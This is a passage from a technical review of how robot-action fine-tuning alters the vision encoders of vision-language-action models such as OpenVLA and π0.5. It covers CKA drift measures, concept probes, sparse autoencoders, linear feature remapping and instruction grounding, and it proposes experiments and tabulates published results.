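$$\text{DriftCKA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\text{CKA}\big(V_a^{\ell},V_b^{\ell}\big)$$

In OpenVLA, the arrangement of the text averages stayed much the same, while those of the image and joint averages changed. In π0.5, the text averages changed most. Shi and colleagues interpret this as π0.5 turning its representation of language into features for controlling the robot.

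Cross-modal CKA also differed between the two models. In π0.5 it was spread broadly over the middle layers and varied considerably between checkpoints and datasets. In OpenVLA it was smoother but often weaker in the middle layers, with high values mostly near the first or last layers. Shi and colleagues suggest that the direction of attention may explain this, since image and text tokens can attend to each other in π0.5 but OpenVLA's image tokens can't attend to the text that follows them.

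OpenVLA's visual drift, a change in how the image tokens arrange the images, must come from the vision encoder, the projector or the language model's layers, and drift CKA doesn't separate these. A VLA trained with a frozen encoder could therefore show visual drift too. Conversely, if the projector cancelled a rotation of the encoder's features, drift CKA would be 1 even though the encoder had lost its contrastive alignment.

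The joint result adds little to the visual one because the joint average gives every token equal weight, and most of the tokens are image tokens. OpenVLA has 256 of them, so with 30 text tokens they would make up about 90% of the tokens averaged. Unless the text tokens have much larger vectors, the joint average will mostly follow the image average.

The stability of OpenVLA's text averages may also be less informative than it seems. Shi and colleagues measured drift on LIBERO, where each suite of ten tasks repeats the same ten instructions over many images. If the text averages form one tight cluster per instruction, CKA can stay high as long as the clusters keep their relative positions, even if the model's representation of finer differences in wording has changed considerably. This makes the drift in π0.5's text averages more notable, since it occurred on the same repetitive data.

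The drift scores also use LIBERO scenes, which come from the robot's training domain, so they don't show how far the features of street scenes or animals moved. The cross-modal comparison includes COCO's everyday photographs, but it compares images with text within one checkpoint, not images between checkpoints.

### How high is a high CKA?

Unrelated features don't necessarily score 0. Suppose two models assign independent random numbers to every image, with $d$ numbers per image. For $N$ images, the expected values of the terms in the formula give approximately

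$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{N+d}$$

Llama 2's internal vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so with 1,000 images, two sets of pure noise would score about 0.80. Real features vary mainly along far fewer directions, which lowers this floor considerably, by an amount that has to be measured. The usual method is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each image's features are paired with another image's, and recompute the score.

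Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run such a baseline, with either shuffled pairs or random features. They also warn that CKA depends on the dataset, the averaging and the choice of checkpoints, so they rely on differences between layers and checkpoints and don't treat any single value as a measure of grounding. The missing baseline matters more for cross-modal CKA, which compares two different kinds of token, than for ranking visual against textual drift within one model. That ranking could still be affected, because image and text averages may have different baseline CKA values.

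Cross-modal CKA is also only loosely related to language-model alignment. It could be 1 if the model arranged images of cups, bottles and knives in the same pattern as the three words, even if each word lay next to the wrong image. Text tokens can also attend to image tokens in both models, so the averaged text tokens may contain information copied from the image. That would raise the score whether or not the model linked the word "cup" to the cup. Processing the text without the image would remove this effect, but a shuffled baseline would not, because shuffling would also separate the copied information from its image.

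### Object names and attention maps

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2026) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL. They used a set of behavioural tasks called VL-Think and also examined the models' internal vectors and attention.

Kachaev and colleagues gave each model COCO images of cups, bottles and knives with questions of the form "Do you see cup?". They extracted the vector for the object's name at layers of the language model and plotted these vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep nearby vectors close together. In the middle layers of Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL, the three kinds of object formed clearly separate clusters, but in OpenVLA the clusters blurred and overlapped. The researchers conclude that training on actions had compressed distinct representations into a narrower space, which they call representation collapse.

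OpenVLA started from Prismatic, so comparing the two is a fair before-and-after test. But the plot shows representations of a word rather than of the image tokens. If the question names the object in the image, every cup image comes with the word "cup", and the three object names already have different vectors in the embedding table. The clusters could therefore be perfectly separate even in a model that ignored the image. Their overlap in OpenVLA shows that something changed, but the change may be in how the model processes words rather than in its visual features.

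OpenVLA's robot training also used a fixed question, "What action should the robot take to…?", so "Do you see cup?" was an unfamiliar prompt. This could blur the clusters even if the model would keep the three words distinct in an ordinary robot instruction. Shi and colleagues similarly note that when a test requires a VLA to answer in words, the model may fail because it has stopped producing ordinary text, even though it still locates the object. Extracting vectors avoids the need for an answer, but the prompt is still unusual. Repeating the plot with robot instructions, and again with the same word for every image, would help separate these explanations.

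t-SNE itself adds some uncertainty. It can exaggerate or hide gaps between clusters, and its result depends on its settings. A retrained probe on the same vectors would give an accuracy figure and could show whether the three classes are really inseparable or just overlap on a flat plot.

Kachaev and colleagues looked at how strongly each model attends to different image patches when asked about an object. They found the clearest patterns in layers 14 to 24. When asked about a plate, Qwen2.5-VL attended mostly to the plate. A fine-tuned OpenVLA had diffuse, noisy attention maps, with attention on the background or other objects.

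Qwen2.5-VL has a different encoder, language model and training data, so the contrast can't be attributed to robot training alone. Prismatic's maps for the same questions would be the right comparison. Kachaev and colleagues also show maps from a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with an extra loss that keeps its visual features close to those of another vision model. These maps are sharply focused on the object. This contrast is better controlled because both models are versions of OpenVLA. It suggests that the training objective affects the attention maps, but it doesn't show that the change is in the encoder, because attention depends on the language model's weights as well as on the visual tokens.

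Shi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern when OpenVLA was choosing movements instead of answering questions. On ten long LIBERO tasks, the patch that received the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object in 96% of samples. In their example images, fine-tuning also moved attention from the background towards the robot and the objects it handles.

Both results can be true, because training on actions may focus the attention used for predicting movements while degrading the attention that follows an object's name in a question. The 96% also includes the robot, which is visible in nearly every image, and the most-attended patch lay on a relevant object in only 36% of samples. Neither figure comes with the rate expected by chance, which depends on how much of the image the robot and the objects cover.

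### Depth information in DINOv2

The CKA scores, t-SNE plots and attention maps all come from inside the language model. *ReVLA* (2024) instead examines one of OpenVLA's vision encoders, DINOv2, and reports that it had lost depth information after robot training. DINOv2's features ordinarily support depth estimation, the prediction of how far each part of a scene is from the camera.

Losing depth information is surprising for a robot model, because reaching for an object depends on its distance. But the camera is usually fixed within each of OpenVLA's datasets, and the demonstrations often take place on a flat table, so an object's position in the image may indicate its distance well enough for the training data. The action loss would then do little to preserve a more general representation of depth. Varying the camera's position in training would test this guess.

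The apparent loss of depth information depends on how the readout is trained. Like the old probe in the axis-swapping example, a readout trained on the original DINOv2 could fail because the features changed direction, and the robot model might still have all the depth information it needs. If a new readout trained on OpenVLA's features also failed, that would be better evidence that the information was lost or had become much harder to extract.

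In either case, the finding shows that an encoder changed, not just the language model. It supports the view that robot training can damage general visual abilities. It is not direct evidence about SigLIP's contrastive alignment, since SigLIP may have changed more or less than DINOv2.

### A direct test of contrastive alignment

A direct test would measure how well SigLIP's image encoder matches its original text encoder before and after robot training. This requires no robot or simulator. OpenVLA is a good candidate because its SigLIP encoder still had the published weights when robot training began.

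The main complication is that OpenVLA's action loss never trains SigLIP's last block or pooling head. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Build a test encoder from OpenVLA's SigLIP up to the penultimate block, followed by the last block and pooling head from the published SigLIP.
2. Run the class names through the published text encoder once, using a template such as "a photo of a {label}", and keep those vectors fixed.
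3. Run the same images through the published encoder and the test encoder, with identical resizing and colour scaling, and classify them by their cosine with the text vectors.
4. On photographs with captions, also measure retrieval, meaning how often the right caption ranks first for an image and the right image for a caption.

If accuracy falls, the encoder may have lost a lot of visual information, or the last block may not have adapted to the changed tokens. To distinguish these, one could retrain the last block and pooling head on captioned images, with the earlier blocks and the text encoder frozen. The published SigLIP should receive the same extra training, and the training data should exclude the test classes as far as possible. If accuracy recovers, the tokens still contain the information. The original alignment would still be lost, because the old text vectors would give wrong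 answers when used with the fine-tuned encoder without the retrained layers.

For a VLA built on PaliGemma, only the pooling head has to come from the published SigLIP. The comparison would then need to cover three encoders: the published SigLIP encoder, PaliGemma's and the VLA's. PaliGemma's VLM training may already have greatly reduced zero-shot accuracy. If it left the encoder near chance, a further loss from robot training would be hard to detect, which is another reason to begin with OpenVLA.

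#### Image sets

The images should range from what the robot saw in training to things it never saw. If accuracy falls on only some of them, those images would indicate how far the effects of robot training spread.

| Images | What a fall in accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Objects cropped from robot recordings held back from training | Loss of alignment even for scenes and objects the robot works with |
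| The same kinds of household object in COCO photographs | Loss that extends to familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings |
| ImageNet photographs of animals, vehicles and buildings | Loss that extends to subjects absent from robot training |

Cropping helps because a kitchen scene may contain a carrot, a pot and a sponge, which makes a single label for the whole image ambiguous. The crops should be large enough that the encoder's errors aren't just due to blur. Comparing each encoder on the same crops removes much of this problem, unless robot training changed how well the encoder handles low-quality images.

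Accuracy alone could miss a partial loss. At CLIP's maximum $t$, if the cosine gap between the right class and the best wrong one narrowed from 0.04 to 0.01, the ratio of their probabilities would fall from about 55 to 2.7, but the label would stay the same. So the test should also record the cosine gap. The energy gap that Nam and colleagues used for CLIP would add a measure that doesn't depend on a particular list of classes. In the axis-swapping example, every image-text score changes by 0.8, so the energy gap is 0.64, although CKA is 1.

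#### Controls

The basic control is a copy of the VLA trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but with its vision encoder frozen. That encoder should score the same as the published one, apart from rounding. Any other difference would point to an error in loading the weights or preparing the images.

Comparing the trainable copy with the frozen one can't identify which aspect of robot training caused a loss. To find out, one could train another copy on the same robot images with captions instead of actions. If both trainable copies lost the same amount of accuracy, the cause would more likely be the narrow range of images or the training through a language model than the actions.

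Another useful test would be to add random changes to the published encoder's weights, matching the size of the real changes in each layer. These random changes could lower zero-shot accuracy just by disrupting the last block. If they lowered it as much as robot training does, the size of the changes would be enough to explain the drop. If they lowered it much less, the direction of the changes learned from robot data would matter too.

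Testing on 10,000 images is probably enough, since the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be half a percentage point. Variation between training runs is harder to deal with, because two VLAs trained from different random seeds may drift by different amounts, and training several copies of a 7-billion-parameter model is expensive. A sensible compromise would be to test the released OpenVLA once and repeat the controlled comparison on a smaller VLA with several seeds. Saving the smaller model's encoder at regular intervals would show whether alignment is lost mostly early in training or throughout it.

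## What happens to concept probes

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its robot model detects a person's hand near the gripper. It could build a concept probe for "hand" on the published SigLIP encoder and apply it to the SigLIP encoder inside the VLA. If robot training changed the encoder, the probe may stop working, and how it fails depends on how the laboratory built the probe.

### Three kinds of probe

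A *text-derived probe* applies zero-shot classification to a single concept. The laboratory scores each image by the cosine similarity between its vector and the text vector for "a photo of a hand", so the probe needs contrastive image-text alignment but no labelled images.

A *linear probe* learns from images labelled as showing a hand or not. For an image with features $z$, it gives the probability of a hand as

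$$p=\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. As Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study how well each layer of an image classifier separates its classes. A *concept activation vector*, which Kim and colleagues popularized in 2018, is a similar direction learned from example images. Researchers also use it to measure how much a model's output changes when its features move that way. Both methods work on encoders that never learned from text, such as DINOv2, but they need a stable feature basis: the concept has to stay in the same direction, at about the same offset.

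A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each feature vector as a sum of a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the basic form, here in slightly different notation:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z-b)\big),\qquad \hat z=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $a$ is called a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. Training minimizes $\|z-\hat z\|^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$, which keeps the reconstruction $\hat z$ close to $z$ and most latents at zero. Researchers then name a latent, such as "hand", by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

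An SAE needs activation statistics similar to those it was trained on, which is a stricter requirement than keeping one concept's direction stable. For example, if every feature vector shifts by the same amount, some latents may become active on every image and others on none.

The names given to SAE latents are also uncertain before any fine-tuning. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on patch features from encoders including DINOv2 and SigLIP, and compared several measures of how interpretable the latents were. The established measures did not correlate with one another, or with a score based on how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from a written explanation of it. A latent named "hand" therefore needs checking against labelled images even on the original encoder.

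### Confident answers from a broken probe

A probe gives a score for any feature vector of the right length, even if the encoder has changed. It can therefore fail without any visible sign.

Suppose a linear probe for hands depends on one feature, $z_1$, and gives $p=\sigma(8z_1-4)$. On the original encoder, $z_1$ is 1 when a hand is present and 0 when it isn't, so the probe gives 98% and 2%. Suppose robot training then moves the information about hands to another feature and leaves $z_1$ at 0.1 for every image. The probe now gives a 4% chance of a hand for every image, so someone monitoring its scores would conclude that the workspace is clear even when a hand is in the gripper.

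Text-derived probes that compare two captions can similarly hide the problem. Suppose drift lowers an image's cosines with "a hand" and "an empty table" from 0.28 and 0.24 to 0.05 and 0.02. The image now matches neither caption well, but at CLIP's maximum $t$ the probability of "a hand" only falls from 98% to 95%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the cosines. Recording the raw cosines as well would reveal this case, but not drift that makes an image closely match the wrong caption.

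SAEs have a partial safeguard, since a large reconstruction error suggests that the features have changed, but the error can stay low even when they have. If drift swaps two axes, as in the earlier example, an SAE with one latent per axis would still reconstruct every image perfectly, but both latents would have the wrong names. Many recent SAEs also keep a fixed number of the largest latents, often 64, so the number of active concepts is about the same on unfamiliar features as on familiar ones.

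### Checking a probe after fine-tuning

The laboratory can check its probe with a set of labelled images and both versions of the encoder:

1. Run the old probe on the original encoder, using images held back from the probe's training. Include images from the robot's camera.
2. Run the same probe, unchanged, on the fine-tuned encoder. Use the same images, layer and method of averaging the patches.
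3. Train a new probe on the fine-tuned features, with the same labels and settings as the old one, and compare the two on the held-back images.
4. Repeat step 3 with the labels shuffled.
5. Fit a linear map from the fine-tuned features to the original ones. Use it to test text-derived probes on concepts that were absent from the images used for the fit.

The first step matters because a probe may already do badly on robot images before any robot training. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet and then trained image classifiers on the SAEs' latents. With an unchanged DINOv2, using latents instead of the original features raised accuracy on sketches from 62.2% to 63.4% but lowered it on artistic renditions from 75.2% to 66.3%. So a change of images can weaken an SAE even when the encoder stays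 the same. Running the original and fine-tuned encoders on the same images separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of new images.

The labelled images should differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Otherwise a "hand" probe may learn to recognize the table that appears in most of the hand images. Theodoridis and colleagues solved this problem for traffic scenes by rendering sets of images that were identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present. A robot simulator could render the same scene with and without a hand. Theodoridis and colleagues also found that probes got worse quickly as objects moved farther away, so the set should include hands that look small.

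Shuffling the labels shows whether the new probe's accuracy is meaningful. A probe with a thousand weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred images, but with shuffled labels it should do no better than chance on held-out images. For video, it's best to give all frames of a recording the same random label. If held-out accuracy then stays high, the probe is probably recognizing recordings that appear in both the training and test images.

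The table interprets the comparison, assuming that the old probe worked on the original encoder and that the shuffled probe is at chance.

| Old probe on the fine-tuned encoder | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The concept kept roughly its old direction and offset |
| Gives wrong labels but still ranks images correctly | Succeeds | The offset or scale changed, and a new threshold may be enough |
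| Fails | Succeeds | The concept is still readable but lies in a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | The concept is no longer linearly readable at this layer, or there are too few labels |
| Succeeds | Fails | Something went wrong in training the new probe |

When a probe trained before fine-tuning fails to detect hands but one trained afterward succeeds, the model still contains information about hands. The laboratory only needs to switch to the new probe, though it will need another after any further fine-tuning that updates the encoder.

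When concept probes fail, the information may still be present in another form. Theodoridis and colleagues found no single direction that encoded an object's orientation in any of the small VLMs they tested, but in some cases the spatial layout of the encoder's features still did. Averaging all the patch features into one vector would remove that layout, so probing the patches separately could reveal information that otherwise seems to have been destroyed by training.

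Steps 2 and 3 differ slightly for an SAE. The laboratory can test whether each named latent still detects its concept on the fine-tuned encoder, then train a new SAE on that encoder's activations and look for a latent that detects the same concept. A new SAE may divide the features differently, though, so a missing latent is weaker evidence that the encoder has lost the concept than a failed linear probe.

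### Mapping the features back to the text space

The linear map in step 5 comes from Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023). In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, they connected ordinary image encoders to CLIP's text encoder by predicting CLIP's image features from each encoder's own. Applied to an encoder before and after fine-tuning, the method looks for the matrix $M$ and vector $c$ that minimize

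$$\sum_x\big\|M z'(x)+c-z(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $z(x)$ is the original feature vector of image $x$, and $z'(x)$ is the fine-tuned one. The fit requires images but no labels or text. If robot training had only multiplied every feature vector by an invertible matrix, as in the earlier compensation argument, $M$ would reverse the change exactly.

The map also repairs old linear probes without new labels. Applying the old probe to the mapped features gives

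$$w\cdot(Mz'+c)+b=(M^\top w)\cdot z'+(w\cdot c+b)$$

so the result is simply another linear probe, with weights $M^\top w$ and a new offset.

With OpenVLA, the map should connect the patch tokens of the penultimate block. The mapped tokens can then go through SigLIP's published last layers, as in the direct test of contrastive alignment. The map must be fitted on enough images that it can't memorize them. It can be evaluated by $R^2$ on new images, the share of the variation in the original features that it predicts. But $R^2$ can be high even if a particular concept has been lost, because least squares favours the directions in which features vary most, and a small hand covering three of 256 patches contributes very little to the total variation.

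The final test should use concepts that do not appear in the images used to fit $M$. If those images contain many cups, $M$ can learn to map the new cup features to the old ones even if it maps most other features incorrectly. If $M$ works for trumpets without having been fitted on any, that is better evidence that the drift was a roughly linear change of the whole feature space. The test should also include concepts that are rare in robot data, because their features may have degraded most.

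Such a linear map can only recover information that the encoder's features contain. Moayeri and colleagues fitted theirs on ImageNet images, using encoders of about 25 million parameters trained only on ImageNet. Self-supervised vision transformers, trained without labels or captions, sorted images into 17 broad categories named in text with 85% accuracy. Most of the encoders also recognized colours better than CLIP, but they were barely above chance at recognizing digits.

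These results also make step 5 harder to interpret. If an encoder that never learned from text can pass a text test after mapping, a fine-tuned SigLIP could pass without having kept any contrastive alignment. Passing shows only that it has kept visual information that a linear map can recover. DINOv2, mapped to the original SigLIP features with the same images, is therefore a useful baseline. If the fine-tuned SigLIP does no better than the mapped DINOv2, its text-based pretraining no longer gives it an advantage on this test.

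The possible results, again on held-out concepts, are as follows:

| Text-derived probe, no map | Text-derived probe, with map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Contrastive alignment largely survived |
| Fails | Succeeds | Alignment was lost, but a linear map restores its use |
| Fails | Fails, though new labelled probes succeed | The information remains, but one linear map can't restore the old space, so each concept needs its own labels |
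| Succeeds | Fails | The map is poor, perhaps because its images were too few or too similar |

### Evidence from adapted encoders

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a VLA's original vision encoder and then run it unchanged on the fine-tuned one, with the possible exception of *ReVLA*'s test of depth information in DINOv2. Related studies have adapted an encoder in another way, trained new probes, or looked at later parts of a VLA.

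The closest experiment with SAEs uses CLIP. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on patch and image features from CLIP's second-to-last layer. They then applied the same SAE to CLIP after adapting CLIP to 11 image classification datasets. For each class, they counted the latents that were highly active both before and after adaptation, and those that became highly active only afterward. The table gives averages per class for four datasets.

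| Dataset | Highly active before and after | Newly active | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy on flower images rose by 32 points with almost no change in the active latents. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes and rarely adds new ones. The main exception was EuroSAT, whose images look least like ordinary photographs.

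This result is encouraging for probes, but it may not apply to VLAs because the adaptation changed none of CLIP's weights. The method, MaPLe, adds a few learnable tokens to the inputs of both the image and the text encoder. Lim and colleagues chose it because unchanged weights let them use one SAE for both the original and adapted models, and they leave full fine-tuning to future work. Training a VLA's encoder can change its features much more, and robot images, like satellite images, differ from ordinary photographs.

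The same data show that stable SAE latents don't guarantee a stable match with text. Accuracy on classes not used in the adaptation training fell on four of the 11 datasets. For cars, it fell from 66.5% to 60.6%, although hardly any of the latents for those classes had changed. MaPLe also alters the text vectors, so the drop may not come from the image encoder.

In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM containing five vision encoders whose weights changed during training. For each question, they used CKA to measure how far each encoder's features had drifted from their pretrained state. They then compared the 17,470 questions that the model answered correctly with the 8,202 that it got wrong. CLIP's features had drifted less on the correctly answered questions, by 0.165 standard deviations, and EVA-02's had drifted less by 0.131. Features had drifted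 more on the correctly answered questions in Pix2Struct, which was pretrained to read screenshots, and SAM, which was pretrained to outline objects, by 0.170 and 0.121 standard deviations respectively.

Ding and colleagues suggest that CLIP and EVA-02 provide stable visual grounding, while the other two encoders have to adapt before they become useful. The effects are very small. If drift is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen correct answer would show less CLIP drift than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55% of the time. The images could also explain the correlation, since dense text may cause both more drift and more errors. And because CKA ignores rotations, low CKA drift doesn't mean that a probe trained before fine-tuning still works.

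Newly trained probes suggest that VLAs keep much of the visual information. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) compared seven VLAs with the VLMs they came from. Xu trained new linear probes on both to read 12 properties of objects, including mass, material and category, and chose the best layer for each. On the image tokens, probe accuracy was higher in the VLAs than in the VLMs, by 2 points on average and by 8 points for mass. On the tokens for the object's name, accuracy was lower in the VLAs for 11 of the 12 properties, including by 10 points for fragility and 8 for mass.

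This corresponds to the "new probe succeeds" column of the first table, but Xu didn't test the old probe. Xu recorded the image tokens inside the language model, so the probes don't isolate the vision encoder. One of the two datasets had only about 15 objects in its test set, and a 2-point average change is probably noise.

Fine-tuning also appears to change the overall statistics of a VLA's features, which matters most for SAEs. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) uses a model's features to look up similar moments in recorded demonstrations. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, the features' main directions of variation depended less on the scene in all eight models examined. Retrieval generally improved, but it fell from 86.9% to 17.9% with features from π0, a predecessor of π0.5. These features come from the whole VLM, so it is unknown how much of the change occurred in the encoder.

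### Sparse autoencoders inside VLAs

Researchers have trained many SAEs on VLAs in 2026, but mostly on parts that come after the vision encoder. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained them on layers of OpenVLA's language model, and on layers of the language model and the action-generating network in π0.5. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) covers five VLAs with more than 520 SAEs. It lists them by transformer layer and describes training them on the activations of action tokens, so it doesn't appear to examine the vision encoders either. Both papers trained SAEs on models that had already learned from robot data, so they don't show whether an SAE trained before that stage would still work after it.

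Jin and colleagues' results show that a small reconstruction error is not enough to validate an SAE. They replaced OpenVLA's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them and let the robot attempt LIBERO tasks. At layer 16, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variance, but success fell from 68.0% to zero. At layer 31, close to the output, it captured 99.5% and success fell to 34.8%. In π0.5, the same procedure left success above 95% at every layer tested.

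They attribute the difference to how the models produce actions. In OpenVLA, a small error can make the model select the wrong action bin, and these mistakes build up over many steps. Failed attempts typically ended with the robot barely moving. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which small errors disturb less. For probes, this implies that the 0.1% of variance an SAE misses may contain something the robot depends on.

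### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the concept is decodable from the features, and the policy may not use it. Theodoridis and colleagues found cases where a probe could detect a concept in a VLM's activations but the model answered a question about it wrongly. They call this a *cognitive failure*. When the probe also fails to detect the concept, they call it a *perceptual failure*.

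Xu found a similar gap in robots. In simulation, Xu added the weight of realistic contents to containers and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. In one task, a mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams and appeared full of coffee. Across six VLAs and 23 tasks, success fell, and most of the models lifted heavy objects much as they had lifted light ones. Three models did change their movements, but they were reacting to the new wording or the changed pixels, and none lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do. These VLAs were trained on simulated objects whose mass depended only on their volume, so the training data gave little indication that a full mug is heavier than an empty one. Still, even if a probe can read mass from a model, the model may not take mass into account when it acts.

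Testing whether a policy uses a concept requires changing the concept in the features and checking whether the action changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes a similar test with text output instead of actions. The method sets one sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent in CLIP's vision encoder to a chosen value for every image token and passes the altered tokens to LLaVA. LLaVA's answers then mentioned or left out the corresponding concept, with no change to the language model. The SAE was trained on the original CLIP and worked in LLaVA because LLaVA keeps CLIP's weights frozen. A fine-tuned encoder would first need a new SAE or probe.

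For a VLA, take two images that are identical except for the concept, one with a hand ($B$) and one without ($A$). Let $v$ be the direction of a newly trained patch-level probe, scaled to length 1. For each patch, replace only the part of $A$'s token that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of $B$'s:

$$h_A'=h_A+\big((h_B-h_A)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The rest of the model then computes its action from the edited tokens. This action can be compared with the actions computed after replacing $A$'s tokens completely with $B$'s and, separately, after making an edit of the same size in a random direction.

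- If the complete replacement changes the action and the edit along $v$ produces most of that change, while the random edit does little, the policy uses the direction that the probe reads.
- If the complete replacement changes the action but the edit along $v$ doesn't, the policy responds to something else that differs between the images.
- If even the complete replacement has no effect, the policy ignores the hand in this situation, however well the probe can read it.

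Calculating $Wv$, where $W$ is the matrix of the projector's first layer, can sometimes show early on that an edit along $v$ won't reach the language model. The edit changes that layer's output in proportion to $Wv$, so if $Wv$ is close to zero, the projector discards this direction.

OpenVLA has two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. If the laboratory edits only SigLIP's tokens, DINOv2's tokens still represent the scene without a hand, and the policy may rely on them. The laboratory should therefore edit both sets of tokens, using a separate probe for each. It can first compare action probabilities on recorded images, which requires no robot, and then run the edited model in simulation to see whether the changes affect what the robot does.

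A fall in success is not enough evidence about a concept, because an edit can also damage the model. To limit the damage, Jin and colleagues add only the change in the SAE's reconstruction to the original activations, which preserves what the SAE failed to capture. Editing single latents this way measurably lowered OpenVLA's success. In π0.5, such edits had almost no effect in the language model's layers, but edits in the action-generating network made the robot fail with almost every score-based method of choosing latents. When most choices cause failure, the failure is weak evidence about any one concept. A change in movement in the expected direction, such as the arm stopping short of the hand, would be much better evidence.

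## What happens to the link between instruction and image

To follow the instruction "put the carrot on the star", a robot has to link each noun to the right part of the image, which is called *grounding*. Drift in the vision encoder could weaken grounding. But a standard VLA doesn't use the encoder's original contrastive alignment with text to find the star, so losing that alignment won't necessarily make the robot choose the wrong place.

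### How a standard VLA finds the star

Suppose OpenVLA's camera shows a carrot and three boards, one of them printed with a star. Llama 2 receives the 256 visual tokens followed by the instruction, and its attention layers bring the two together. In each layer, the token for "star" (token $i$) gives every token $j$ that it can attend to a weight

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}},\qquad q_i=W_Q h_i,\quad k_j=W_K h_j$$

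Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the tokens' current vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the dimension of $q_i$ and $k_j$. The "star" token takes in information from the other tokens in proportion to these weights. If the patches that show the star get large weights, the token takes in information about them, possibly including their position. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel. The action tokens come last and can attend to the words and directly to the image.

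The attention formula resembles CLIP's zero-shot classifier, since both apply a softmax to dot products, but no step in the model computes a contrastive score. The vector for "star" comes from Llama 2, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ learned to match it with visual tokens during VLM training.

If the visual features drift, robot training can adjust the projector or $W_K$ to compensate, but only for words that affect the actions in the robot data. If the word "star" never appears in that data, a broken link for it doesn't increase the training loss. The link survives if the features for stars moved in the same way as those for carrots, because the same adjustment then repairs both. If they moved differently, "star" may no longer match the right image patches.

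Grounding should therefore stay intact for concepts that are common in robot instructions and get worse for rare ones. But changes in the language model could produce the same pattern, even with a frozen encoder.

### A policy that relies on CLIP's match

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OTTER*, describe a policy that does use contrastive alignment to follow instructions. OTTER keeps CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder and freezes both. Let $w_i$ be CLIP's vector for piece $i$ of the instruction, $v_j$ its vector for image patch $j$, both scaled to length 1, and $p_j$ a code for the patch's position. For each piece of text, OTTER computes

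$$u_i=\sum_j \frac{e^{w_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{w_i\cdot v_l/\tau}}\,(v_j+p_j)$$

The result is an average of the patches, weighted towards those that match the word. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the best match, and it is the only part of this step that training changes.

CLIP's pretraining never compared individual patches with words. To get a cleaner match between the two, Huang and colleagues therefore take the patch vectors from the output of CLIP's last attention layer instead of CLIP's final output. A small transformer then predicts the next 12 movements from the selected features, the arm's position and a summary of the instruction.

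This selection depends on small differences in cosine similarity. Suppose 3 of 256 patches show a carrot and have a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "carrot", while the others have 0.20. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the three carrot patches get 99.6% of the weight. If drift narrowed the difference from 0.10 to 0.01, they would get 3.1%, and the policy would receive little more than an average of the whole scene. Unlike in OpenVLA, later steps could not easily recover the carrot's position.

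Huang and colleagues trained several versions on 724 demonstrations of ten pick-and-place tasks with a real Franka arm. They then ran 100 trials on those tasks and 70 on tasks with new objects or new combinations of object and destination. Every scene contained two or three distracting objects.

| Policy | Image encoder | Selects patches by word | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
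| OTTER | CLIP, frozen | Yes | 68% | 62% |
| OTTER with CLIP fine-tuned | CLIP, fine-tuned | Yes | 26% | 15% |
| OTTER without patch selection | CLIP, frozen | No | 29% | 4% |
| OTTER without pretrained vision | Small encoder from random weights | Yes | 17% | 11% |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on the same tasks | SigLIP and DINOv2, already trained on robot data | No | 30% | 9% |

Unfreezing CLIP lowered success by 42 points on the training tasks and 47 on the new ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's understanding of vision and language, citing its lower success on new tasks. But the fine-tuned version also did badly on the training tasks, so it may have failed to learn them, perhaps because 724 demonstrations are too few to train CLIP's weights.

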